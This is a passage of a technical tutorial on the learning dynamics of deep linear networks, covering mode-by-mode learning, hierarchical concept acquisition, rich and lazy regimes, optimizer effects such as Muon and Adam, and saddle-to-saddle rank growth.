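They plotted three curves for each of seven modes: one from the formula, one from a linear network trained from small random weights, and one from a network with the nonlinear function tanh in its hidden layer. Tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off for large inputs. A nonlinear network has no single matrix W₂W₁ to decompose, so for the tanh network they computed the correlation between its inputs and outputs and measured how much of each mode that correlation contained.

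The formula was a reasonable approximation in both cases, though the simulated networks tended to reach half strength later than predicted. Saxe and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between modes and, in the nonlinear network, to the leveling off of tanh. The linear simulation is good evidence that the order of learning does not depend on the special starting point used to simplify the mathematics, at least when the starting weights are this small.

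The nonlinear simulation supports much less. Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement is "likely to be problem dependent", and they do not expect the solution to stay accurate once the nonlinearity matters. A tanh network with small weights is nearly linear at first, so the solution should describe its early training. A linear network can also solve the task used in the simulation, so the nonlinear network did not need to learn anything the linear theory leaves out.

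Some later papers leave out the warning. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) credits the 2013 paper and later work with showing experimentally that the results extend to deep nonlinear networks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites the 2013 paper for the claim that nonlinear networks closely resemble the solved equations. Readers who see such claims should check which task and nonlinearity support them.

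### Why broad distinctions come first

So far we have taken the strengths of the modes as given. To explain why a network learns one thing before another, we also need to know what makes a mode strong. The 2018 paper, published in final form in 2019, explains this for hierarchical data. It is about how people acquire concepts. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones, and their concepts can change little for a long time and then reorganize abruptly. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had shown a similar progression, and Saxe and colleagues wanted to derive it mathematically.

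One of their data sets has four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and seven properties. All four items share one property. The two animals share another (they can move), the two plants share another (they have roots), and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Write 1 where an item has a property and 0 where it does not. Apart from a constant factor, the resulting table has four modes:

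- What all the items have in common, with strength √7, or about 2.6
- Animals against plants, with strength √3, or about 1.7
- Canary against salmon, with strength 1
- Oak against rose, with strength 1

The mode for animals against plants is stronger than the last two because more properties contribute to it. Moving and roots together add 2 to its squared strength. The four individual properties together add another 1, because flying and swimming occur only among the animals, and bark and petals only among the plants. Only flying and swimming contribute to the mode for canary against salmon, and its squared strength is 1. With u₀ = 0.001, the half-learning times are about 1.5τ for the mode common to all items, 2.2τ for animals against plants, and 3.5τ for the two finest distinctions.

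The hidden layer changes along with the output. Its response to an item depends on the item's position along each mode, multiplied by √u for that mode. Canary and salmon produce almost the same hidden activity until the network learns to tell them apart, and then their representations diverge. Rotating the whole pattern of hidden activity gives an equally valid solution, so two networks that start from different small random weights end up with the same similarities between items but different individual neurons. The training history here therefore explains the geometry of the hidden layer but not what any single unit does.

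The theory also accounts for temporary mistakes. If the stages are well separated, the output for "can fly" when the input is the salmon is 1/4 after the first mode, because one item in four can fly. The mode that separates animals from plants raises it to 1/2, because one animal in two can fly. The output returns to the correct value, 0, only when the network learns to distinguish the canary from the salmon. The total error falls throughout, while the error on this one property rises and then falls. Saxe and colleagues compare these mistakes to false beliefs that children sometimes hold, such as the belief that worms have bones. They prove that a network with a single weight matrix never makes them, because all its modes grow together and their contributions cancel from the beginning.

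A data set of four items could be a special case, so the 2018 paper also analyzes a general model of hierarchical data. The items are the leaves of a tree. Each feature starts at the root with a random value of +1 or −1, which passes down the branches and flips on each one with a small probability. With many independent features generated this way, two items are more alike the more recently their branches split.

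Apart from one mode that is the same for all items, each mode of such data contrasts the branches that leave a single node of the tree and is zero for all items outside those branches. The squared strength of a mode is a sum with one term for its own level of the tree and one for each finer level. A broader distinction has every term that a finer one has, plus at least one more, so it must be stronger. For a tree like the one in the 2013 simulation, with 32 items and a flip probability of 0.1, the mode that separates the two halves of the tree should be about three times as strong as the modes that separate neighboring items, and the network should learn it in roughly a third of the time. If every node has the same large number of branches, the learning time grows exponentially with the depth of the distinction in the tree.

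The proof covers only data of this kind, and hierarchy alone does not guarantee that the network learns broader distinctions first. Saxe and colleagues construct other hierarchical data in which items from neighboring categories tend to have opposite properties. The finer distinction then becomes the stronger mode, and the network learns it first. They use this to suggest why people often name things at an intermediate level, saying "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin". In the 2019 version, they also analyze a special case with correlated inputs. They find that the correlations speed up learning when they line up with the distinctions that matter for the task, and slow it down when they do not.

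Modes must also stand out from noise to be learned. The 2018 paper considers a category of items that tend to share certain features, hidden among many unrelated items and features. A linear network does not learn the category at all below a threshold that depends on the category's size and how reliably its members share their features. The threshold is fairly low, and a category of 40 items and 40 features can exceed it among 1,000 items and 1,600 features.

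The paper compares the network with children only qualitatively, by the order and general shape of learning. It does not fit its curves to measurements of individual children. Saxe and colleagues also concede that a linear network covers only a small part of human knowledge of meanings. For instance, it cannot make its answer depend on context.

There is recent evidence that broad distinctions are strong modes in language data. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of which others. They found that words closer together in its hierarchy appear near each other in text more often. They then proved that, for an idealized tree with this pattern, the leading directions of word vectors separate broad branches first and then progressively finer ones. In a small taxonomy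 of organisms, the second direction separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

The prediction held for word2vec, a simple method that derives word vectors from such co-occurrences, and largely held for the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. Nava and Wyart conclude that a language model can represent concepts hierarchically without a special mechanism for hierarchies. But they studied only vectors from trained models, so their result supports only the part of the argument that concerns the data. Testing whether a language model also learns the broad distinctions first would require examining checkpoints from its training.

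## Checking when learning goes in stages and when it does not

The exact solution predicts that a linear network learns its modes from strongest to weakest, with visible plateaus if the starting weights are small enough. Practical training often violates the conditions behind this prediction. Some violations only blur the stages, while others remove the order or reverse it:

| Condition | What happens if it fails | How the loss curve looks |
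|---|---|---|
| Small, balanced initial weights | All modes grow at about the same rate | Smooth fall from the first step |
| Whitened inputs | Input variance changes the order, or modes interfere | Stages in another order, or a long tail |
| Well-separated strengths | Similar modes rise together | One large drop in place of several |
| Small steps | The strongest modes overshoot and may never settle | Jumps up and down between steps |
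| Full-batch gradients | The order survives, but learning takes longer | Stretched, noisy stages |
| Plain gradient descent | With Muon, all modes grow together and weak ones finish first | Fast fall without plateaus |

Several failures produce similar curves, so the curve alone rarely shows which condition failed. Identifying it also requires knowing the initial weights, the data and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

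### Large or unbalanced initial weights

In a decoupled mode, u = ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ, and a² − b² keeps its initial value, c. Since (a² + b²)² equals (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², this becomes

τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u)

With c = 0, the right-hand side is 2u(s − u), which gives the S-shaped curves of the exact solution. Now let a start at a large value A and b at zero, so that c = A². If A² is much larger than 2s, the square root hardly changes during training, and

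τ du/dt ≈ A²(s − u)

The strength s still determines where the mode ends up, but not how fast it gets there. Every mode reaches half its final strength after 0.69τ/A². The network learns like one with a single weight matrix, because its first layer acts as a nearly fixed multiplier.

The full equation shows how the order fades as A grows. These are the half-learning times for the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1:

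| Strength s | A = 0.1 | A = 1 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92τ | 0.33τ | 0.0069τ |
| 2 | 1.67τ | 0.48τ | 0.0069τ |
| 1 | 3.00τ | 0.60τ | 0.0069τ |

With A = 0.1 the layers are badly unbalanced, since one of them starts at zero, yet the modes are as well separated as before. Imbalance matters only when c is large compared with s. Saxe and colleagues reach the same conclusion for small c in a supplement, where they solve the case of unequal a and b. (Their formula for ab there is too large by a factor of two, so their equations do not exactly match the one above.)

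The initial weights can be too large for staged learning even if each one is tiny. In a real layer, a and b are the lengths of lists with one weight per hidden unit. If the weights are random with a typical size of 0.01, the squared length of each list is about 0.01 with 100 hidden units and about 100 with a million. With a million units, the two lists are almost at right angles, so u still starts near 0.1, but a² + b² is about 200 and all the modes learn at nearly the same rate. Wider networks therefore need smaller initial weights to learn in stages. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* uses a variance of 12⁻³ for the initial weights of a 12 × 12 matrix, which makes the squared length of each list about 0.007.

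### Rich and lazy learning

Researchers call training with small initial weights the rich regime because the network's internal features change substantially, whereas in the lazy regime they barely change. With A = 10 and s = 4, b rises from 0 to 0.4 while a rises only from 10 to 10.008. From a small, balanced start, both would grow from near 0 to 2.

Suppose the first weight matrix starts as ten times an orthogonal matrix, which puts the network in the lazy regime, and the inputs are the canary, salmon, oak and rose from the earlier example. The hidden responses to the canary and the salmon initially differ as much as those to the canary and the oak, and training barely changes them. In the rich regime, training makes the hidden responses to the two animals more similar to each other than to the responses to the plants. Training history therefore explains much less about the hidden features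 in the lazy regime, where they come from the random initial weights and training mostly determines how the output layer uses them.

To tell whether features changed, one has to compare the hidden responses before and after training, because the loss curve can look the same either way. If the second layer starts at A and the first at zero, u follows exactly the same smooth curve. But now the hidden layer starts with no response to any input and ends with a response of s/A along each mode, so it has acquired the structure of the task.

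Theorists often describe lazy learning with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In the lazy regime, the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training and determines how the network's outputs change. A network can also switch from one regime to the other. One hypothesis is that grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, is a switch from lazy to rich learning.

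Later exact solutions cover more starting points. They build on Kenji Fukumizu (1998), who showed that a balanced network follows a matrix Riccati equation, a kind of nonlinear equation with known solutions, even if its modes start out coupled. Lukas Braun and colleagues (2022) used this approach for networks whose initial weights already contain knowledge, and Clémentine Dominé and colleagues (2024) extended exact solutions to the transition from lazy to rich learning.

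The equation for a single mode shows why prior knowledge matters. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode with strength 4 and then trains on a task that does not contain it, so that s = 0 and the equation becomes τ du/dt = −2u². Then u falls to a tenth of its initial value after 1.1τ but takes 12τ to fall to a hundredth. Forgetting lacks the initial plateau seen when learning from small weights, but it has a long tail, so a fine-tuned network can keep a trace of the old task for a long time.

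### Correlated inputs and similar strengths

Saxe and colleagues extend their solution to correlated inputs, provided that the inputs' main directions of variation coincide with the input directions of the modes. Let d be the sum of the squared inputs along a mode's direction, which is 1 for whitened inputs. For balanced weights, the mode then follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − du)

The mode's strength still initially grows at a rate of 2s/τ, but it ends at s/d instead of s. Suppose the correct outputs come from multiplying one input direction by 1 and another by 2, and that d is 4 for the first direction and 1 for the second. The input-output correlation matrix then has strengths 4 and 2. From u₀ = 0.001, the half-learning times are 0.86τ and 1.90τ, so the network learns to multiply by 1 before it learns to multiply by 2. Ranking the modes by their strength in the finished network would therefore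 give the wrong learning order.

A linear network that learns to reproduce its own input is an extreme case. It learns the directions in order of their variance, but each one ends at a strength of exactly 1, so the order can't be recovered from the finished map.

When the input correlations are not aligned with the modes, the modes no longer evolve separately. For example, a network might have two inputs of variance 1 with a correlation of 0.8, and a target output equal to the first input. Both inputs predict the output, so a network with small initial weights starts by using them in the ratio 1 to 0.8. The best weights in that ratio are about 0.56 and 0.45, which remove 92% of the squared error. To remove the rest, the network has to shift weight from the second input to the first. This is slow because the two inputs rarely differ much, so the loss curve has a long tail. A reader could mistake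 the tail for a second, weaker mode, although this task has only one.

Stages are also hard to see when modes have similar strengths. Modes of strength 4 and 3.9 that start at 0.001 reach half strength 0.02τ apart, while each takes about 0.55τ to rise from 10% to 90%. Smaller initial weights would separate them, but u₀ would have to be about 10⁻⁷⁴ for the gap to be as long as the rise. If two modes have exactly equal strengths, like those that distinguish canary from salmon and oak from rose, the network learns them together from any balanced start that gives them equal initial strengths, and its rank rises by two at once.

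### Gradient noise

The noise from the random batches of stochastic gradient descent slowed the depth-six network described earlier but did not change its order of learning. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* also derives how strongly the noise affects each mode. For two balanced weight matrices, aligned modes and exact labels, the variance of the noise in u is proportional to

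u²(s − u)²

The noise vanishes at u = 0, so random batches do little to push a network away from a nearby saddle. This helps to explain why learning still goes in stages when batches are random. The noise is greatest when the mode reaches half its final strength, or 60% with four matrices, and vanishes again at u = s. If the labels contain random errors, though, the learned mode keeps fluctuating around s.

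The paper tests this on linear networks that learn three modes of strength 1, 0.7 and 0.4, mostly with a learning rate of 0.005 and a single example per batch. As predicted, the noise along each mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode. The timing matched less well, because stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all three modes, while a simulation of the paper's continuous model took about 30. The order of learning is therefore a more reliable prediction than the waiting times.

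The same experiments test two assumptions that theorists usually leave untested. Most leakage between modes stayed small, but a few leakage terms rose temporarily while the network learned a mode. Networks with ordinary random initial weights became more balanced in relative terms, mainly because their weights grew while the absolute difference between layers changed little. They never became as balanced as networks that started balanced.

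### Steps that are too large

Gradient flow approximates gradient descent well only if the steps are small given the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, gradient descent overshoots and moves away if the learning rate λ exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. In many deep networks, the sharpness rises during training to about 2/λ and then stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

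*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) calculates what happens in linear networks when λ is slightly too large even for the flattest solution. In a balanced network with L weight matrices, the curvature along a mode of strength s is L·s^(2 − 2/L), so stronger modes have more curvature and become unstable first. With two matrices and a largest strength of 4, the curvature is 8 and the limit for λ is 1/4.

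In their experiment, a network of three 50 × 50 matrices learned modes of strength 10, 9.5 and 9. By their formula, the strongest mode becomes unstable at λ = 0.0309, the next at 0.0331 and the last at 0.0356. The simulations agreed with the formula. With λ between the first two limits, only the strongest mode kept oscillating, alternating between a value above its target and one below it. With λ above the last limit, all three modes kept oscillating.

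In another run, the loss first fell in jumps from saddle to saddle, as in gradient flow, and then began to oscillate. Large steps therefore do not always remove the stages, but they can keep the modes that should finish first from settling. If a loss curve oscillates like this, one can lower the learning rate and see whether the oscillation stops.

Large steps also affect the balance between layers. For the two weights a and b, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − λ²(s − ab)². With tiny steps this factor is almost 1, so the imbalance survives, as it does in gradient flow. If the error never settles at zero, the factor keeps falling below 1 and the imbalance shrinks. Ghosh and colleagues prove a similar result for deeper networks, but only for small initial weights and a limited range of learning rates, so their result is not evidence that large steps can turn a very lazy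 network into a rich one.

Their main result describes the oscillations that remain once the layers are balanced and the modes aligned. They expect nonlinear networks to behave differently, because in those networks a step that overshoots can leave the valley and lead to a different solution.

### Muon and Adam

The choice of optimizer can remove the order altogether. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives all the singular modes of each weight matrix's gradient approximately the same strength before taking a step. It has become popular because it trains networks quickly, and the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used it.

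Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare its learning dynamics with those of gradient descent. Their theory concerns a simplified version called Spectral GD, which equalizes the strengths exactly and leaves out momentum (the running average of past gradients that Muon uses). In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, aligned modes and tiny initial weights, each mode then follows

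u = min(t², s)

We measure time in units of how long Spectral GD takes to grow each active singular value of a weight matrix by 1. In our example, all three modes reach a strength of 1 at t = 1, when the weakest stops growing. The mode with target strength 2 stops at t = 1.41, and the mode with target strength 4 stops at t = 2. Gradient descent finishes them in the opposite order. Under Spectral GD, the summed squared error falls from 21 to 10, then to 4, then to 0 at these three times, without levelling off in between. This is because the gradient near a saddle is tiny but still points in useful directions, and Spectral GD takes a full-sized step in those directions.

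In one test, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits. Each training image also contained a bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so the network could use either the shape or the pixel. They then tested it on images in which the shape and the pixel indicated different digits. The network mostly followed the shape when trained with stochastic gradient descent and the pixel when trained with Muon. When they made the pixel brighter, however, Muon eventually did better than stochastic gradient descent at recognizing digits without the pixel. This fits the theory, in which gradient descent favors the stronger feature, but the comparison is qualitative because nobody can calculate the strength of either feature in such a network.

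Learning everything at once can also keep a network from finding what its tasks have in common. In a second test, a linear network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, and the same simple rule connected every pair. The network trained on only 14 of the 49 pairs. With stochastic gradient descent, it learned the rule once, in a shared layer of rank about 4, and applied it correctly to all 49 pairs. With Spectral GD, it fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly but failed on most of the others.

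A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as in steps of 2. When trained with Muon, it counted poorly in steps of −2. All these experiments ran in minutes on a single processor, so they are weak evidence about what Muon does in a large language model.

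Adam, long the usual optimizer for deep networks, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so all the weights move at about the same speed as long as their gradients change slowly. If each mode had its own input, hidden unit and output, Adam would learn all the modes at the same rate, much as Spectral GD does. In general, though, each weight contributes to several modes, so the order in which Adam learns them depends on how they are spread over the weights, not only on their strengths.

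In the test with the bright pixel, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy on plain digits than those trained with Adam or Muon. Researchers had argued that gradient descent relies more than Adam or Muon on misleading features, because it favors simple features. Which optimizer does better evidently depends on whether the stronger feature is also the useful one.

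## Tracing rank growth from saddle to saddle

When a linear network with small initial weights learns its modes one at a time, the rank of its input-output map rises by one with each mode. In the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the network passes close to maps of rank 0, 1 and 2 before it reaches the correct map of rank 3. Each of these maps is the best fit of its rank, and the weights that produce the first three are saddles.

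The network also has other saddles. The gradient can be zero when each mode is either fully learned or not learned at all, and three modes allow eight such combinations. The combination with all three modes learned is the solution, and the other seven are saddles, including one where the network has learned only the weakest mode. Training that starts with weights near zero visits only three of the seven because of the way small weights grow near a saddle.

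### Why the strongest remaining mode wins

Near zero, the map W₂W₁ is tiny, so the network's error is almost exactly C, the whole matrix it has to learn. If we drop the terms that are negligible for small weights, which is called linearizing the equations, the two lists of weights for mode k follow

τ daₖ/dt = sₖ bₖ

τ dbₖ/dt = sₖ aₖ

The sum aₖ + bₖ grows as e^(sₖt/τ) while the difference aₖ − bₖ shrinks, so the two lists soon become nearly equal and both grow at rate sₖ/τ. Their product, the mode strength u, grows twice as fast. By t = τ, the weights for the modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 have grown by factors of about 55, 7.4 and 2.7, and the strongest mode's lead keeps growing. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, compare this to power iteration, a standard method that finds a matrix's leading direction by repeatedly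 multiplying a vector by the matrix.

All the hidden units take part in this growth. They come to respond to the same input direction and drive the same output direction, each with its own weight, so a network with a hundred active units can still compute a rank-1 map.

Once the network has learned the first mode, the remaining error is C without that mode. The other modes still follow the same linear equations, except along the first mode's hidden direction, where competition shrinks the weights of mode k at a rate of at least (s₁ − sₖ)/τ. At right angles to that direction, the weights grow without competition at the rate sₖ/τ. The second mode therefore has to grow in a new hidden direction, which is why learning it raises the rank.

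The second mode's weights grow from the start of training, before the network reaches the second saddle. The length of the plateau between the first two modes therefore depends on both s₁ and s₂. If all modes start from the same strength u₀, the plateau lasts roughly (τ/2)(1/s₂ − 1/s₁) ln(1/u₀).

### How cleanly the stages separate

The linear equations also show how much of the other modes is present when the first one emerges. If all weights start at about ε, the leading direction reaches order 1 after a time of (τ/s₁) ln(1/ε). By then the next direction has grown from ε to

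ε · e^(s₂t/τ) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove this estimate for the linearized equations with random Gaussian initial weights. If several modes share the largest strength, s₂ in the formula becomes the next lower strength. The table shows the size of the remainder for two pairs of strengths:

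| Two strongest modes | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 4 and 3.6 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

With strengths 4 and 2 and ε = 0.01, the weights are close to rank 1 when the first mode emerges. With strengths 4 and 3.6, the second direction is more than half as large as the first at that point, so the two modes seem to emerge in a single stage. Separating these modes as clearly as those with strengths 4 and 2 would require initial weights of 10⁻¹⁰. These values are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the linear approximation breaks down as the weights reach order 1.

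Zhang and colleagues connect the estimate to invariant manifolds. If the weights have exactly rank r in this sense, their rank cannot rise above r under gradient flow, so a network whose weights are almost rank 1 stays close to the rank-1 manifold as it moves towards a saddle on it. Their theorem covers the growth near zero, and they describe their argument for the later stages as heuristic. They also find nested saddles of this kind in nonlinear architectures.

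Deeper networks separate modes more clearly, which matters most when two modes have nearly equal strength. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) define incremental learning for starting values that are small but not infinitesimal. Two modes count as separate if the stronger one nearly reaches its final value before the weaker one has changed much. For a simplified model with the same mode equations, they calculate the largest starting value that allows this. As the ratio r of the two modes' strengths approaches 1, this limit shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) with two layers, but only as a power of r − 1 with three or more.

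The difference is large in practice. Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 3.6, and the stronger must reach 90% of its final value before the weaker reaches 10%. The equations then limit the starting strength to about 10⁻¹⁸ with two weight matrices (about 10⁻⁹ per layer), or about 0.0004 with three (about 0.08 per layer). Gissin and colleagues conclude that incremental learning is possible in two-layer models but hard to see in practice. They prove that the exponential dependence also holds for gradient descent with small finite steps.

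### What changes while the loss is flat

The weights can change direction considerably before they are large enough to affect the loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network with whitened inputs. Its second layer starts at zero, and its first layer starts as a small multiple of a random matrix with orthonormal rows. This initialization requires no knowledge of the modes, unlike the one in the exact solution. The parameter ρ sets the squared size of the initial weights.

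They find that the network's leading directions line up with the target's within a time that does not depend on ρ. For a target with mode strengths 4 and 2, the squared misalignment of the first direction shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4t/τ), up to a constant factor. The network's mode strengths become visible only after a time proportional to log(1/ρ). Smaller initial weights therefore delay the drop in the loss but not the alignment.

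The whole sequence of saddles has been proved for this network. Mode k appears at about time (τ/2sₖ) log(1/ρ), and until the next mode appears, the network computes the best fit of its current rank. Martin and colleagues credit earlier papers with showing the same sequence in two-layer networks. They add the case of networks with very many modes, whose strengths are so close that the separate steps merge. The network still learns the modes from strongest to weakest, but the loss falls smoothly.

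In linear networks with three or more weight matrices, a classifier can form during the first plateau. *The Accuracy Well* shows that the input-output map, while still tiny, can develop a component in the direction of the full target before the network leaves the saddle at zero. Classification depends only on which output is largest, so the network may already classify inputs correctly while its loss has hardly changed. Researchers who date the start of learning by the first drop in the loss would miss this early learning.

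### Greedy low-rank learning

Whitened inputs fix the modes in advance. In other tasks, such as matrix completion, learning one direction changes which direction should come next. A network doing matrix completion learns the entries of a matrix from a few observed ones. The loss depends only on the observed entries, so the best rank-1 fit need not be part of the best rank-2 fit.

Li and colleagues describe training on such tasks with an algorithm they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. They study matrices of the form W = UUᵀ, to which the general case reduces. The algorithm goes as follows:

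1. Start from W = 0, which has rank 0.
2. Find the new direction along which the loss falls fastest, and add a very small component in that direction.
3. Run gradient descent with the rank limited to its new value until the gradient is zero.
4. Stop if no further direction lowers the loss. Otherwise return to step 2.

In step 3 the whole matrix can change, including directions from earlier rounds. Some older greedy algorithms keep those directions fixed and adjust only their coefficients. In experiments on completing low-rank matrices, Li and colleagues' algorithm predicted missing entries better than one of these older algorithms.

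The algorithm's path should match that of gradient flow from infinitesimal weights. Li and colleagues prove this for the first round if one direction is strictly the best at the start. If the rank-1 solution already minimizes the loss, they prove under mild further conditions that gradient flow ends there too. For each later round, their theorem assumes that the network approaches the next saddle with some component left in the best escape direction. They also trained on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible. Over 20 random starts for each initial scale, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely as the initial weights shrank.

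Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, find similar dynamics for networks of any depth without assuming balanced layers. They prove that as the initial weights shrink to zero, the network leaves the saddle at zero along a path that a network with one unit per hidden layer could follow. This requires the gradient at zero to have a single largest singular value. The result holds with probability 1 for two or three weight matrices and with probability at least 1/2 for more, because the proof does not rule out that deeper networks get stuck near zero.

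They conjecture that the path continues from rank 1 to rank 2 and so on until it reaches a solution. There are two obstacles to proving this. The first, which Li and colleagues avoid by assumption, is that the network might arrive at the next saddle with no component along the best escape direction there. Random initial weights almost certainly have such a component at zero, but by the next saddle, training has shaped the weights and they might have lost it.

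The second obstacle arises only with three or more matrices. Near zero, all the weights are small and the loss has a simple form. At the rank-1 saddle, the loss curves upwards along the directions the network already uses and is very flat along the directions it must take to escape. The proof for the first escape doesn't carry over to this mixture of curved and flat directions.

The evidence for the conjecture is experimental. Jacot and colleagues trained a network with four weight matrices and 100 units per hidden layer to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. The network passed through three plateaus, which matched the saddles of their version of the greedy algorithm.

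Later papers do not always distinguish what was proved from what was conjectured. *InRank* (2023) notes that Jacot and colleagues prove only the rank-1 case, but it credits Li and colleagues with a proof of greedy low-rank learning in matrix factorization without mentioning the assumption about later rounds. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) still describe a proof covering all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

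Two-layer diagonal linear networks multiply each input feature by the product of two weights specific to that feature, so the rank of such a network is the number of features it uses. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) gives a complete result for these networks. It proves that in the limit of vanishing initial weights, training for linear regression jumps from saddle to saddle. At each saddle, the network fits the data as well as it can under a constraint on which features have nonzero weights.

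An algorithm computes each saddle and jump time in order. It resembles LARS, a method for solving the Lasso, a form of linear regression that favors solutions with few features. The proof does not require whitened inputs, but the architecture makes the problem easier than in ordinary linear networks because the possible directions are the features themselves, and training only has to select among them.

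### How rising rank selects a solution

Matrix completion usually has infinitely many solutions because the loss depends only on the visible entries. When the rank rises during training, the point where training stops determines which solution the network learns. If the best rank-1 fit reproduces every visible entry, the loss and its gradient are both zero there, so training stops without reaching higher-rank solutions, even though the network could represent them.

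Researchers first tried to describe this preference with a norm, a measure of a matrix's size. Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. As Li and colleagues recount, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued in 2019 that perhaps no single norm can describe it. In the 2019 analysis, training from small weights speeds up the growth of large singular values and slows the growth of small ones, and depth strengthens both effects.

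Li and colleagues then gave a counterexample to the conjecture. They embed this small matrix, with one missing entry, in a larger symmetric one:

```
[  1   100 ]
[ 100   ?  ]
```

The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has 1 in the missing entry. The only rank-1 completion has 10,000 there, and its nuclear norm is about 50 times larger. Gradient flow from tiny weights finds the rank-1 completion because it fits all the visible entries at rank 1, which leaves no error to drive the rank higher.

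Whether 10,000 is the right answer depends on where the matrix came from. A preference for low rank helps when the true matrix has low rank. In another experiment, Jacot and colleagues hid 80% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 and varied the initial weights. With large initial weights, the networks ended with almost full rank and predicted the hidden entries no better than guessing zero for each. With small ones, the error on the hidden entries approached zero. Even small initial weights don't guarantee the lowest possible rank in every task, because the first direction of a greedy path is fixed before any others are tried.

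Stopping early changes the result only if the network's rank would otherwise have increased. Once the network has fitted noise-free entries of a rank-1 matrix exactly, further training has no effect. If the visible entries contain noise, no low-rank matrix fits them exactly, and the network eventually leaves the low-rank saddle and fits the noise.

Suppose the modes of strength 4 and 2 in our example are real and the mode of strength 1 is noise. Starting from u₀ = 0.000001, the second mode passes 90% of its final strength at about 4.2τ, and the third passes 10% of its own at about 5.8τ. Stopping training between these times yields both real modes and little noise. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the third mode passes 10% slightly before the second passes 90%, so no stopping time gives as good a result.

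In a network with a single weight matrix, however, all modes grow together, so early stopping makes the outputs smaller without removing the noise mode. Martin and colleagues describe training time in the two-layer network as a limit on rank, but add that this limit helps only if the strongest directions come from the signal rather than from noise. If the noise mode had strength 3, the two-layer network would learn it before the real mode of strength 2.

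### Recognizing rank growth in a training run

Checkpoints give direct evidence of rank growth. For a linear network, one multiplies the weight matrices at each checkpoint, computes the singular values of the product, and checks whether they rise one after another as the loss drops. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* reports that in a depth-six network, the sharp drops in the loss coincided with increases in numerical rank, the number of singular values above a chosen cut-off.

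The measured rank depends on the cut-off. With a fixed cut-off of 0.1, the example with u₀ = 0.000001 goes through ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we count every singular value above 10% of the largest one, the network starts at rank 3, because all three are equally small. This count falls to 1 by 0.6τ, although the strongest mode has reached only about 0.0001, and later rises back to 3. Both counts are correct, but the second measures the relative sizes of the singular values regardless of the map's overall size, so it also reflects the silent alignment.

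A second test is to repeat the run with smaller initial weights. This should delay every drop that comes from learning a mode, with the longest delays for the weakest modes. A drop with an outside cause, such as a scheduled cut in the learning rate, would still happen at the same training step.

Low rank in the finished network is weak evidence that its rank grew from saddle to saddle. A narrow layer limits the rank however the network is trained, and a low-rank target leads to a low-rank solution when the data determine the whole map. The initial weights can also have low rank already. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. When the initial rank was lower than the task required, the loss fell exponentially at first and then showed plateaus and further drops, so the network moved between saddles without having started near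 one. When the initial rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell quickly without plateaus, and the final weights had low rank even though the rank had never grown.

The number of plateaus can also differ from the number of rank increases. A linear network with a single output has a map of rank at most 1, so it cannot go through a series of rank increases, whatever its training data. A second plateau in such a network must have another cause, such as the slow correction that correlated inputs require.

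## Extending the prediction to nonlinear networks

In a linear network, rank measures how much of the task the network has learned, but a nonlinear network has no single matrix whose rank we could use. A ReLU network, for example, applies φ(z) = max(0, z) in its hidden layers, so its output consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. To predict stages in such a network, we need another quantity to track and a reason why training should increase it step by step.

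Zhang and colleagues propose counting the units that a network effectively uses. A unit can be a hidden neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position of an image). A solution is simple if the same architecture could express it with few units. Simple solutions have low rank in a linear network and few kinks in a ReLU network.

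### Small networks inside large ones

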